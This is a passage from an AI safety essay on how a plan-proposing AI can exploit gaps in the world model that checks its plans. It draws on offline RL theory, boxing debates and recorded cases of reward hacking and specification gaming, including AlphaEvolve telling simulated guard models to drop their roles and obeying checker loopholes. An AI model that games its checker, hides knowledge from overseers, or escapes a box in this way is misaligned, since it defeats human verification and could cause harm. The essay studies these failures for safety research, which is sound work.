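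The worst-case error is hard to establish even in states that the tests visit. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that total variation error is hard to estimate directly. An observer sees which next state occurred, but not how probable the alternatives were. To rule out, with 95% confidence, an unmodelled event that has a probability of 0.0001 in a given state, the observer would have to watch the system pass through that state about 30,000 times without seeing the event. The observer would have to repeat this for every state and action, unless some theory, such as the physics of flowing water, connects one state with another.

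### When errors no longer average out

If a model's errors are as often too high as too low, they should roughly cancel over a long plan or over many plans, provided the plans were fixed before the data was collected. They can fail to cancel when a plan depends on the errors.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study learning from a fixed set of data, where the learner can't try new actions. They split the performance gap between the learned policy and the best one into three parts. The first is the total overestimate along the learned policy's own path, which they call "spurious correlation". The second is the total underestimate along the best policy's path, which reflects how well the data cover that path. The third is any failure to find the policy that looks best, which causes no loss if the search is exact.

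The best policy doesn't depend on the data, so in the simplest cases unbiased errors along its path average out to zero. The learned policy is chosen using the data, so the optimizer's curse applies to the estimates along its path, and the overestimates there don't average out.

Suppose there are ten options, all truly worth 0. Nine have been measured 100 times each and the tenth only once, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average for each of the nine is typically off by 0.1, while the estimate for the tenth is typically off by 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will pick the tenth about 44% of the time, and when they do, its estimate is about 0.9 too high on average. The tenth is picked so often because it was measured only once.

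A policy chosen using the data therefore needs a stronger guarantee than one fixed in advance. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) provides one by bounding the error for all policies at once. The amount of data required is inversely proportional to how often the rarest combination of state and action appears in the data, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable. If the reservoir is below 30 on one day in 100,000, the rarity of such days largely determines how many records the operator needs.

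Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation by being pessimistic. They subtract from each estimate an allowance for its possible error. The allowances must be large enough that, with high probability, they cover the errors for all states and actions at once. When they do, no estimate is too high, so the learned policy can't favor an action because its value was overestimated. In the example with ten options, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate reduces the chance of picking the tenth from 44% to under 3%.

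A verifier could similarly demand a larger margin for plans that enter poorly observed states. This would work even against an informed proposer, provided that the margin covers every error. But the theory assumes that the data come from the same system in which the policy will run. The last river survey was good but predates the gravel, so a margin based on its measurements would be too small at the bridge.

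In Jin and colleagues' setting, the policy and the errors are correlated only because both depend on the same data. An informed proposer's knowledge of the river also connects the two directly, and more of the same kind of data would not remove that connection.

### Finding the pair

The exploitability theorem proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that a planner will come across one or that the pair will matter if the planner does.

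In the example with the two adjustable probabilities, a planner that knows only the model would naturally follow the model's gradient. It would raise early release by 2 points and holding back by 1, which also adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 units of value in reality. The harmful change, raising early release by 4 points and lowering holding back by 3, also looks good in the model, but this planner has no particular reason to choose it. Choosing it on purpose requires some knowledge of the real gradient.

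Some experiments with planners of this kind found little exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) used a simulated navigation task to compare a planner that combines gradients with random sampling against planners that only sample. All of them overestimated their reward by a similar amount, and the paper found no evidence that gradients led to more exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards were close when the task was to swing up a two-part pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

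These results are mildly reassuring about searching proposers on short tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about informed proposers, because the planners had no information beyond what they had learned from their data.

An informed proposer doesn't need exact information either. Suppose it estimates the real gradient in the dam example as (1, 1.5) instead of the correct (1, 2). It then calculates that the change of 4 points up and 3 points down lowers the real value by 0.5. The true loss is 2, four times the estimate, but the proposer only needs the right sign to pick out the harmful change.

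## Recorded cases in which a search or an attacker used what the checking model left out

Records from video games, electronics, Wi-Fi security and mathematics are less reassuring than those planning experiments. In each, a search program or a person found something missing from a model, a proof or a piece of scoring code. The searchers differed a lot in what they knew about reality, from an agent that had never played the real game to security researchers who had read software that a proof didn't cover.

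### An agent that had seen only the model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, a scenario from Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750.

To build the copy, the researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They then trained neural networks to predict what the next moment would look like and whether the player would die. A search algorithm adjusted the 1,088 numbers in a very simple controller to make the controller survive as long as possible in the copy. The controller never played the real game during this training.

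In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. The agent can't do either in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

The copy has a temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then ran them 100 times in the real game. The last column below shows the result of a check they did not use, which approves a controller if it averages more than 750 in the model.

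| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | False approval |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | False approval |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | Correct approval |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | Correct approval |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | Needless refusal |

A player that moves at random averages 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than random movement.

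These two rows are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does, so almost any controller would score close to the maximum. A proposer would run into that error without searching for it. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they vanish only when the player moves in a particular way.

At higher temperatures, the model's fireballs move less predictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. This makes the model's errors harder to exploit, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the model was so difficult that the controller learned less. The higher settings work a little like a cautious checking model, but finding the best one took trials in the real game, where dying does no harm.

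Ha and Schmidhuber also remark that their controller could read the network's hidden state, the internal numbers the network uses to track the game. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. The agent therefore knew a great deal about the checking model, though it had never seen the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think this access helped it find ways to manipulate the copy, but it's hard to say how much, because all five controllers in the table had the same access.

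A network trained on random play is easy to exploit, but hand-written physics has gaps too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The playing area had no edge at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers then added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area.

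Fixing the missing boundary left other gaps in the simulator, which the agents then found. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the game. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground.

The hide-and-seek agents exploited bugs in the simulator, but they had never encountered real physics and so could not distinguish those bugs from physical laws.

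### Search on real hardware

A search program can also use facts that are not in any model if it tests its candidates in the real world. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) designed an electronic circuit using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better designs of each generation and varies them. He scored each candidate by loading it onto a real chip and measuring how well it performed. The chip was a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections the user can set.

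The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal without a clock or external components. This was difficult because the signals repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second, while a logic cell reacts within billionths of a second. Evolving the circuit took thousands of generations, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021).

Engineers usually design for such chips with a digital model, in which cells pass zeros and ones along their connections. The evolved circuit occupied a block of 10 by 10 cells. Thompson later tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant. For many cells this made no difference, but a few affected the circuit's performance even though no chain of connections led from them to its output. That is impossible in the digital model, so the influence presumably travelled through something the model leaves out, such as the shared power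 supply or electrical coupling between nearby parts of the chip.

Thompson's circuit worked, so it isn't a false approval. An engineer who trusted the digital model would have made a different mistake, damaging the circuit by removing the apparently useless cells. The case shows that a proposer can benefit from a fact about the world without understanding it. The algorithm used no knowledge of electronics and selected circuits only by their measured performance.

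In a later experiment, a search on real hardware did produce a false approval. Bird and Layzell (2002), as retold by Dharna and colleagues, used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the frequency. They scored each circuit on whether it produced any output, how close the output was to the right frequency, and how steady it was over a 2-millisecond sample.

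The best circuit had a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers in the lab. This signal was steady enough over the 2-millisecond sample to score well. The sample covered only 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and a longer one would probably have exposed the circuit.

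The score came from a real measurement, not a mathematical model of the circuit. Bird and Layzell had still made assumptions about what could produce a good measurement, and they hadn't considered the computers in the room. They found the problem by examining the output with an instrument that wasn't used for scoring.

### People who knew more than a proof's model

The searchers so far knew only what the search told them about the world. The next two cases involve people who knew how real software behaves, and systems that came with mathematical proofs.

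When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic.

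The theorem was correct, and the attack doesn't reveal the key or fake anyone's identity. But the proof's model covered only the agreement on the key and left out the moment when a device installs the key and starts using it. Real devices could install the same key twice. Reinstalling it resets counters, and the encryption is secure only if those counters never repeat under the same key.

By Vanhoef's account, he came across the flaw while checking a claim for a different paper. He was reading the OpenBSD operating system's code for the handshake and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. He found the flaw by questioning a step that the proof's model leaves out, without a large search. Software updates now prevent the reinstallation, and Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) have since proved security for the repaired protocol in a model that includes key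 installation.

A Wi-Fi attacker can only choose the circumstances in which the protocol runs, whereas a proposer writes the whole plan. If anything, this gives the proposer more freedom to steer towards a gap in the checking model.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. The researchers read code and ran tests, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

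Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system and the network. The proofs relied on assumptions about how this layer behaves, for example when a message is very large or a request to the operating system fails, and these assumptions were sometimes false. Three other bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

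The eleven bugs are like the gravel under the bridge in the reservoir example, because in both cases the model was wrong about the world. The three specification bugs are like the campsite missing from the safety rules. The two tool bugs have no counterpart in the example. A counterpart would be a mistake in the verifier's own arithmetic.

The proofs seem to have kept protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems, out of these three. The remaining bugs were concentrated at a small, predictable boundary between what the developers had proved and what they had assumed. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test this boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An informed proposer would probably start there too, and it wouldn't need to find any error in the proof.

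### AI systems and the code that scores them

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The user supplies the scoring code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem.

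In the first problem the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring code approximated the integrals numerically, which typically means evaluating the function at a limited number of points. If a function varies wildly between those points, its true integral can be very different from the calculated one. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score.

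Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can calculate the integrals of these functions as finite sums, so it doesn't miss anything between sample points. With the same restriction, AlphaEvolve beat the previous records on several related problems. The restriction prevents false approvals by limiting which plans the AI can propose.

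On other problems, they wrote the scoring code so that particular tricks wouldn't pay:

| Goal | Possible trick | Safeguard in the scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| A polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Moving corners very close together or very far apart | Fixing the polygon's overall size and penalising short sides |
| Seven or more equal cylinders that all touch each other | Using nearly parallel cylinders, for which rounding errors matter | Requiring the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100 |
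| A set of points with no convex polygon of a given size | Placing points almost on top of each other or almost in a line | Automatic failure |
| Equal spheres that touch a central sphere without overlapping | Leaving tiny overlaps | Accepting only overlaps so small that a theorem turns the arrangement into an exact one |

Each of these safeguards addresses a trick that mathematicians could foresee. Georgiev and colleagues used a stronger check, one that can err only on the cautious side, for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem. The task is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the scoring code calculated the largest object that could follow it.

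Standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control, so the researchers divided the object into small cells, moved it in very small steps, and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor all the way. This proves that the volume is at least 1.81, which is less than 2% below their best estimate of 1.84 and still larger than the volumes of two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77. An odd path gains no volume from such a check, because doubtful cells aren't counted.

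AlphaEvolve's knowledge is easiest to see in a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented. Three guards stand in front of three doors, one of which has $110 behind it. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only when the question is about the prize behind the first door. The player doesn't know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions. In the experiment, cheap language models played the guards.

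AlphaEvolve quickly found questions that would win the $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. But the questions were convoluted, and the cheap models playing the guards often answered them wrongly, so the strategy averaged only $83. AlphaEvolve identified the guards' poor reasoning as the bottleneck and tried simpler wordings, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed in its notes that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". It began telling the guard models to drop their roles and answer truthfully, which eventually earned the full $110.

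Guards who followed the rules would ignore such an instruction, and the liar would still lie, so the trick would not always find the prize. The honest strategy is better in the actual puzzle but scored worse in the simulation, so the two strategies form an exploiting pair as defined in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

AlphaEvolve's notes also gave a reason the trick should work. The guards were language models instructed to play a role, and a well-written prompt can often override such instructions. This is outside knowledge about how a modeled guard differs from a real one. Search helped as well, because AlphaEvolve received feedback on how much each new wording earned.

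Developers have also started to use language models as checking models for real actions. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that language world models used to vet agents' commands mispredicted up to 95% of cases in some categories, partly because they lacked knowledge of the real system.

### Telling knowledge from search

An experiment to isolate the effect of knowledge would keep the task, the check and the amount of search the same, and change only what the searcher knows about reality. The Doom and hide-and-seek agents show the effect of search alone. Thompson's circuit and the accidental radio came from search algorithms that got feedback from the real world but started with no knowledge of it. AlphaEvolve combines knowledge and search, so its results don't separate their effects.

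Two of the accounts in Dharna and colleagues come closer to a comparison. In one, an agent playing NetHack, an old dungeon game, had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The researchers used a language model's judgments of progress as an extra reward. The agent was scored as successful 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature on the screen change appearance at random. The scoring code recorded a success once a creature next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle.

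Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same game. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led to deeper exploration, including of rarer game mechanics. This suggests that outside knowledge can help find a loophole, but the methods also differed in other ways.

In the other account, from Minecraft, more relevant knowledge seems to have had the opposite effect. Because of a glitch, an item could appear in the player's inventory even though the player hadn't made it, and the reward still counted it. An agent that started from a broad model of human play learned to use the glitch. An agent that started from a version specialised in the opening minutes of human games did not, although it could have earned the same reward that way. The researchers hypothesise that the second agent already understood better how to make real tools. Making real tools also earns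 more reward overall, because they lead to much larger rewards later in the game and the fake ones are useless.

The Wi-Fi flaw and the bugs in proved systems are the best evidence that knowing more than the model is enough to find its gaps. Vanhoef did very little searching and relied on a fact about real devices that the proof's model lacked. But these cases are not controlled comparisons, because nobody measured how long someone without that knowledge would have taken to find the same flaws. Published discoveries also leave out the experts who looked at a proof's assumptions and found nothing.

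The two would be just as hard to separate after an accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that harmful deviations can come from deliberate manipulation or arise without an attacker, for example from incomplete data, and that attributing them requires telling these causes apart. If the town floods after the operator follows the schedule 14, 8, 8, the flood looks the same whether the proposer picked that schedule at random, chose it for the revenue, or knew about the gravel.

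## Whether a capable system can be kept from knowing more than its checker

If nobody can tell after a flood what the proposer knew, the operator wants to be sure beforehand that it didn't know about the gravel, or that the checking model included it. So either the checking model has to contain everything relevant that the proposer knows, or the developers have to train the proposer so that it learns no more than that model contains.

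### Why the proposer usually knows more

An operator wants a proposer that knows a lot, because a system that understands rivers and electricity prices writes better schedules than one that doesn't. But people have to read the checking model and agree that it is right, and a verifier has to prove things about it. Both tasks get harder as the model gets more detailed.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple (2023) expects an AI system's plans for very large tasks to be too complex for people to check by hand. He hopes a team of people can check the specification and the model's basic concepts instead, because scientific principles are usually much simpler than the blueprints engineers derive from them.

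Proofs also require simplification, because a verifier can't examine every possible state of a river separately. It groups similar states and reasons about the groups. In the comments under his list, Dalrymple agreed that this trades computing time against the tightness of the bounds, but argued that the bounds can still be valid for the detailed model. If they are too loose to justify a plan, the plan stays in the box, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a useless system instead of a runaway one. Even valid bounds don't account for the gravel, because the detailed model never included it.

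In cyclone forecasting, the most accurate model is not the best understood. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model needs data only on a 28-by-28-kilometre grid, much coarser than meteorologists had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. Google DeepMind says that how the model does so well at this resolution is an open research question. An operator who insisted on a model that people fully understand would have to accept worse forecasts.

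### Greenblatt and Skalse on how much the model must know

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued about this in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' abstract. Greenblatt understood the plan to require an interpretable model that predicts the world about as well as the AI system does. He thought that building one was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. (A commenter on *Davidad's bold plan for alignment* (2023) had similarly found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider.)

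Skalse answered that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI system may produce, so it doesn't need to match the AI system at prediction in general.

Greenblatt doubted that this makes the job much easier, since almost anything can affect a safety variable indirectly. He compared it to building an interpretable program that predicts the next word only in lower-case scientific papers. Such a program would have less to cover, but he thought it would be just as hard to build as one for all text.

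The reservoir example gives both of them some support. The specification mentions only the reservoir and the embankment, but whether the river overflows depends on the gravel, which may depend on landslides upstream and on whether anyone has dredged the riverbed. To predict all that, the modellers would need to know a great deal about the valley. They don't have to predict it, though, if a surveyor measures the riverbed every month. And if the dam's gates can release at most 12 a day, the model can be wrong about the gravel without approving a plan that causes a flood. This is the kind of reduction in modelling work Skalse had in mind when he mentioned the range of outputs.

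Greenblatt accepted that people can check an AI system's outputs where ordinary tools for it exist, but asked what else a world model would let them check. He didn't think a perfectly interpretable model as smart as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be useful for checking anything. Skalse agreed that it wouldn't help much with safety proofs. He wrote that GPT-3's abilities are "wide but shallow", while a checking model mostly needs ones that are "narrow but deep".

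Greenblatt also thought a cautious model wouldn't help much, because if it couldn't tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, it would have to refuse all code.

### What a better-informed proposer could use

Skalse supported his case with examples of things people can already prove and one he hoped they could prove later. All his examples leave out most of the world, but some give a better-informed proposer much more opportunity to use its extra knowledge than others do.

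The safest case is a proof that a computer program will finish within a fixed amount of time and memory. The proof covers every possible input, so a proposer gains nothing by knowing which inputs will come. It could gain an advantage only by knowing something about the machine, such as a fault in the memory chips.

Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. This works well when the earthquake is the only threat, because a bridge's weaknesses don't affect where or when an earthquake strikes. But a proposer that designs the bridge may be able to choose the site, the materials and the shape of the foundations. If the ground at one permitted site turns soft when shaken, and the model treats all the sites alike, the proposer can put the bridge there. Even the climate may matter, since floods can wash away the riverbed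 around the piers.

Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. A better-informed attacker can look for a false assumption or a step the proof doesn't cover, as Vanhoef did with Wi-Fi. The attacker may also know that a user can be talked into reading out a password, which would expose the message even though the proof is still correct.

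Skalse's example for the future was a detailed model of the human body that a verifier could use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. He acknowledged that no such model exists and that current methods couldn't reason with one at scale, but he thought AI tools might make this possible fairly soon. The verifier could then check the work of AI systems that develop drugs, even if they knew many things the model didn't cover.

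Greenblatt's objection seems strongest in this example. A harmless chemical can become poisonous when the liver breaks it down or when the patient takes another medicine. The question about the chemical is narrow, but the answer can depend on most of the body's chemistry. A proposer that knew more about the liver than the model includes could choose a chemical whose harm the model doesn't predict.

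Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argued that nobody can predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating a whole body. Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it is enough to show that the virus can't enter human cells. A verifier would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

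The smaller question removes much of what a proposer might exploit, because what the virus would do inside the body no longer matters. The proposer could still exploit an error in the model of how the proteins interact. It could also do harm without infecting anyone, such as with a virus that attacks crops, although a broader specification could cover that.

Skalse thought the model might not need much detail either for a property such as never communicating outside a trusted channel. Dalrymple had been more worried about this kind of property. In *Side-channels* (2022), he pointed out that a running computer gives off information in every direction, for example through timing, sound and magnetic fields, and that this is very hard to suppress completely. A model that covered only the network connections would miss these signals.

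A narrow model is therefore most promising where the proposer can affect the safety variables only through a few channels that people have built and can inspect. If a plan works through a living body or the behaviour of many people, the model will probably leave out something that a capable proposer knows.

### Training the proposer only inside the model

Dalrymple's early plan also limited what the proposer could learn. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he published under his online name, davidad, the world model is the only source of information for the system that searches for plans. AI modules would first help people build a model that they fully understand. The developers would then throw these modules away and train a completely new policy on simulations from the model, without giving it any direct access to data. (In March 2024 Dalrymple marked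 the draft as largely outdated and referred readers to his later plan for Safeguarded AI.)

A policy trained this way can still be useful. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. She says this was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, although nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error.

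A proposer that has only ever seen the checking model can't have read about the gravel in a local newspaper. It can still find the model's errors by searching, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did when it learned to make fireballs vanish. Restricting what the proposer sees therefore removes only the advantage that comes from outside knowledge. It also prevents the proposer from warning anyone about the gravel.

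Even without outside data, the proposer may be able to work out that the model is wrong. Dalrymple wanted models that connect different levels of description, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and two levels can contradict each other. Suppose the reservoir model contains equations for how rivers carry gravel and a fixed limit of 20 at the town, taken from an old survey. The equations imply that gravel has since built up under the bridge and that the river now floods above 17, but nobody has done the calculation, so the verifier uses 20. A proposer that does the calculation will find the contradiction and may reasonably guess that the survey is out of date.

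Real observations can have the same effect once the system is in use. An operator who asks for a new schedule every three days has to tell the proposer how full the reservoir is, and will probably pass on readings from the river gauges too. If the river keeps running higher than the model predicts for a given flow, a capable proposer can infer that something is blocking it. The operator can give the same readings to the people who maintain the model, but they may take longer to reach the same conclusion.

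### Inputs that would be equally likely in another universe

Dalrymple proposed in *Side-channels* the stricter condition that developers should train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds had built it and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early, inaccurate picture of the atom. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet this condition. Training on simulations of semi-rigid objects with random shapes, moving under Newton's laws, would be riskier but more useful for engineering.

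The condition works because of Bayes' rule. After seeing an input x, the system's odds that it is in our universe and not the other one are

P(ours | x) / P(other | x) = [P(x | ours) / P(x | other)] × [P(ours) / P(other)].

If x is equally likely in both universes, the first factor on the right is 1, and the odds don't change however cleverly the system reasons. Dalrymple concluded that developers don't have to assume a superintelligent system could deduce every physical fact by pure thought.

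The system must also learn nothing from the computer it runs on. Dalrymple would remove clocks, network access and every source of randomness, so that the program always computes the same result from the same inputs. Commenters doubted that this would be enough. A program might add up a long list by giving an eighth of it to each of eight processor cores. Because computers round off as they add, the last digits of the total depend on how the program divided the list, and the system could learn something about the machine from those digits.

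Dalrymple thought that many such details would be common on alien computers too. He estimated that at least 10% of those computers would share our special format for extremely small numbers, so the format would reveal at most about 3.3 bits of information. A commenter replied that every small design decision adds a few more bits. Ten independent details of 3.3 bits each could pick out one computer design among ten billion. That matters to someone worried about a system hacking its way out, but rounding errors contain no information about a particular riverbed, so they wouldn't help a proposer find the gravel.

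Hardware faults seem to matter even less. Dalrymple cites error rates between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and he puts the training of GPT-3 at 1 to 3 million device-hours. Such a run would average between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults, and any fault would be close to random. The commenters made a better point about timing. If a program can find any process on the chip whose outcome depends on how long something takes, it may be able to use that process as a crude clock.

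### The cost of ignorance

Soon after Dalrymple's proposal, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) argued that developers could keep a system ignorant in this way with "no performance penalty". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that there is a penalty, because a system that understands people, language, technology and the economy can do many tasks that a system that knows nothing about them can't.

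The post's author replied that technology, and perhaps the economy, might be safe to include, unlike politics and social life. Byrnes pointed out that this contradicts Dalrymple's condition. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, as would the clothing industry if people lived underwater. A system designing faster computer chips would have to know in detail how today's factories work, and Byrnes thought only a few extremely narrow parts of such a project would be the same in a universe with different physics. The author conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much an ignorant system could do.

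The reservoir schedule could be one of those narrow parts. The operator could remove the labels and ask for three numbers that add up to 30, meet certain limits and give the highest revenue at given prices. The proposer would not need to know that the numbers stand for water. But ordinary optimisation software can solve this problem, so the operator would have little reason to use a powerful AI for it.

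Developers could instead start with ordinary training data and remove the dangerous parts. The post predicted that a system would have no chance of learning virology if developers left it out of the data. That might work for a subject people can name, although they would also have to remove whatever implies the missing facts. Here, though, the dangerous knowledge is whatever the checking model lacks. Modellers who could list those facts for removal could add them to the checking model instead.

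Few developers have tried to keep capable systems ignorant. Beren (2023), in *Boxing might work but we wont use it*, gave up on such techniques because he no longer believed people would use them, though he had no technical objection. Microsoft had by then connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through Bing. Leading systems of 2026 also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a proposer built from one would start with a great deal of knowledge that no checking model contains.

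### A limit on capability

Ammann excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone, which limits the proposer's capability rather than its data. At the lower end of capability, she wants the approach to cover systems more capable than those that could significantly help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm. She thinks the approach best suits scientifically well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

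Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained in his reply that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann's essay partly answers this by arguing that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. But narrowing the application may not close the knowledge gap, because even a narrow application can depend on something chaotic, as running a reservoir depends on the weather.

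Hurricane forecasts from 2026 show that an AI system can predict better than an official source without discovering new physics. Up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. The model had learned from existing atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

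Lowry adds that the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because people deciding on an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. People may likewise have good reasons to prefer a checking model that is not the most accurate available.

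A proposer with a better forecast than the checking model could cause harm even if the model's probabilities were accurate. Suppose a storm will cross one of 100 valleys, each with its own reservoir, and the checking model gives each valley a 1% chance, which proves accurate over many storms. The rules allow the operator to fill one reservoir to the top if the flood risk is at most 1%, so the verifier would approve filling any one of them. A proposer that picked a reservoir at random would cause a flood in 1% of storms, but one that knew the storm's path could pick the reservoir in that valley and cause a flood every time.

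DeepMind's present advantage is much smaller than that. If the valleys lie side by side along a coast, a forecast with 30% less error might narrow the 100 valleys down to about 70. A hostile proposer could then raise the chance of a flood from 1% to about 1.4%. The operator could remove the problem by assuming that the storm may cross any valley, however unlikely, but the verifier would then reject any plan that leaves a reservoir full.

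### What reasoning alone can reveal

A proposer can also learn that a model is wrong without any new data about the world. For nearly thirty years, computer scientists based many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n, meaning that for some constant δ > 0, no method can solve all puzzles in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

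In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√(log n)). Each extra variable still multiplies the work, but by a factor that slowly approaches 1 as the puzzles get larger.

The algorithm has no practical use and did not break any cryptography that people rely on. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions). That includes every puzzle that fits in any computer's memory.

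The result showed, without any observations, that an assumption experts had used for decades was false. Proofs that rely on that assumption no longer establish their conclusions. A checking model for a computer network might similarly assume that an intruder can't solve a certain problem quickly. If the proposer had discovered a fast method and not disclosed it, all the proofs about the network could be valid and the proposer's plan could still let an intruder in.

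A month earlier, an OpenAI model had proved a similar result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and air flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, some quantity, such as the flow's speed, grows without limit, and the equations no longer describe a real fluid. There is no reason to think a dam could produce such a flow, but a verifier that assumed smooth flows always stay smooth would have been relying on something false.

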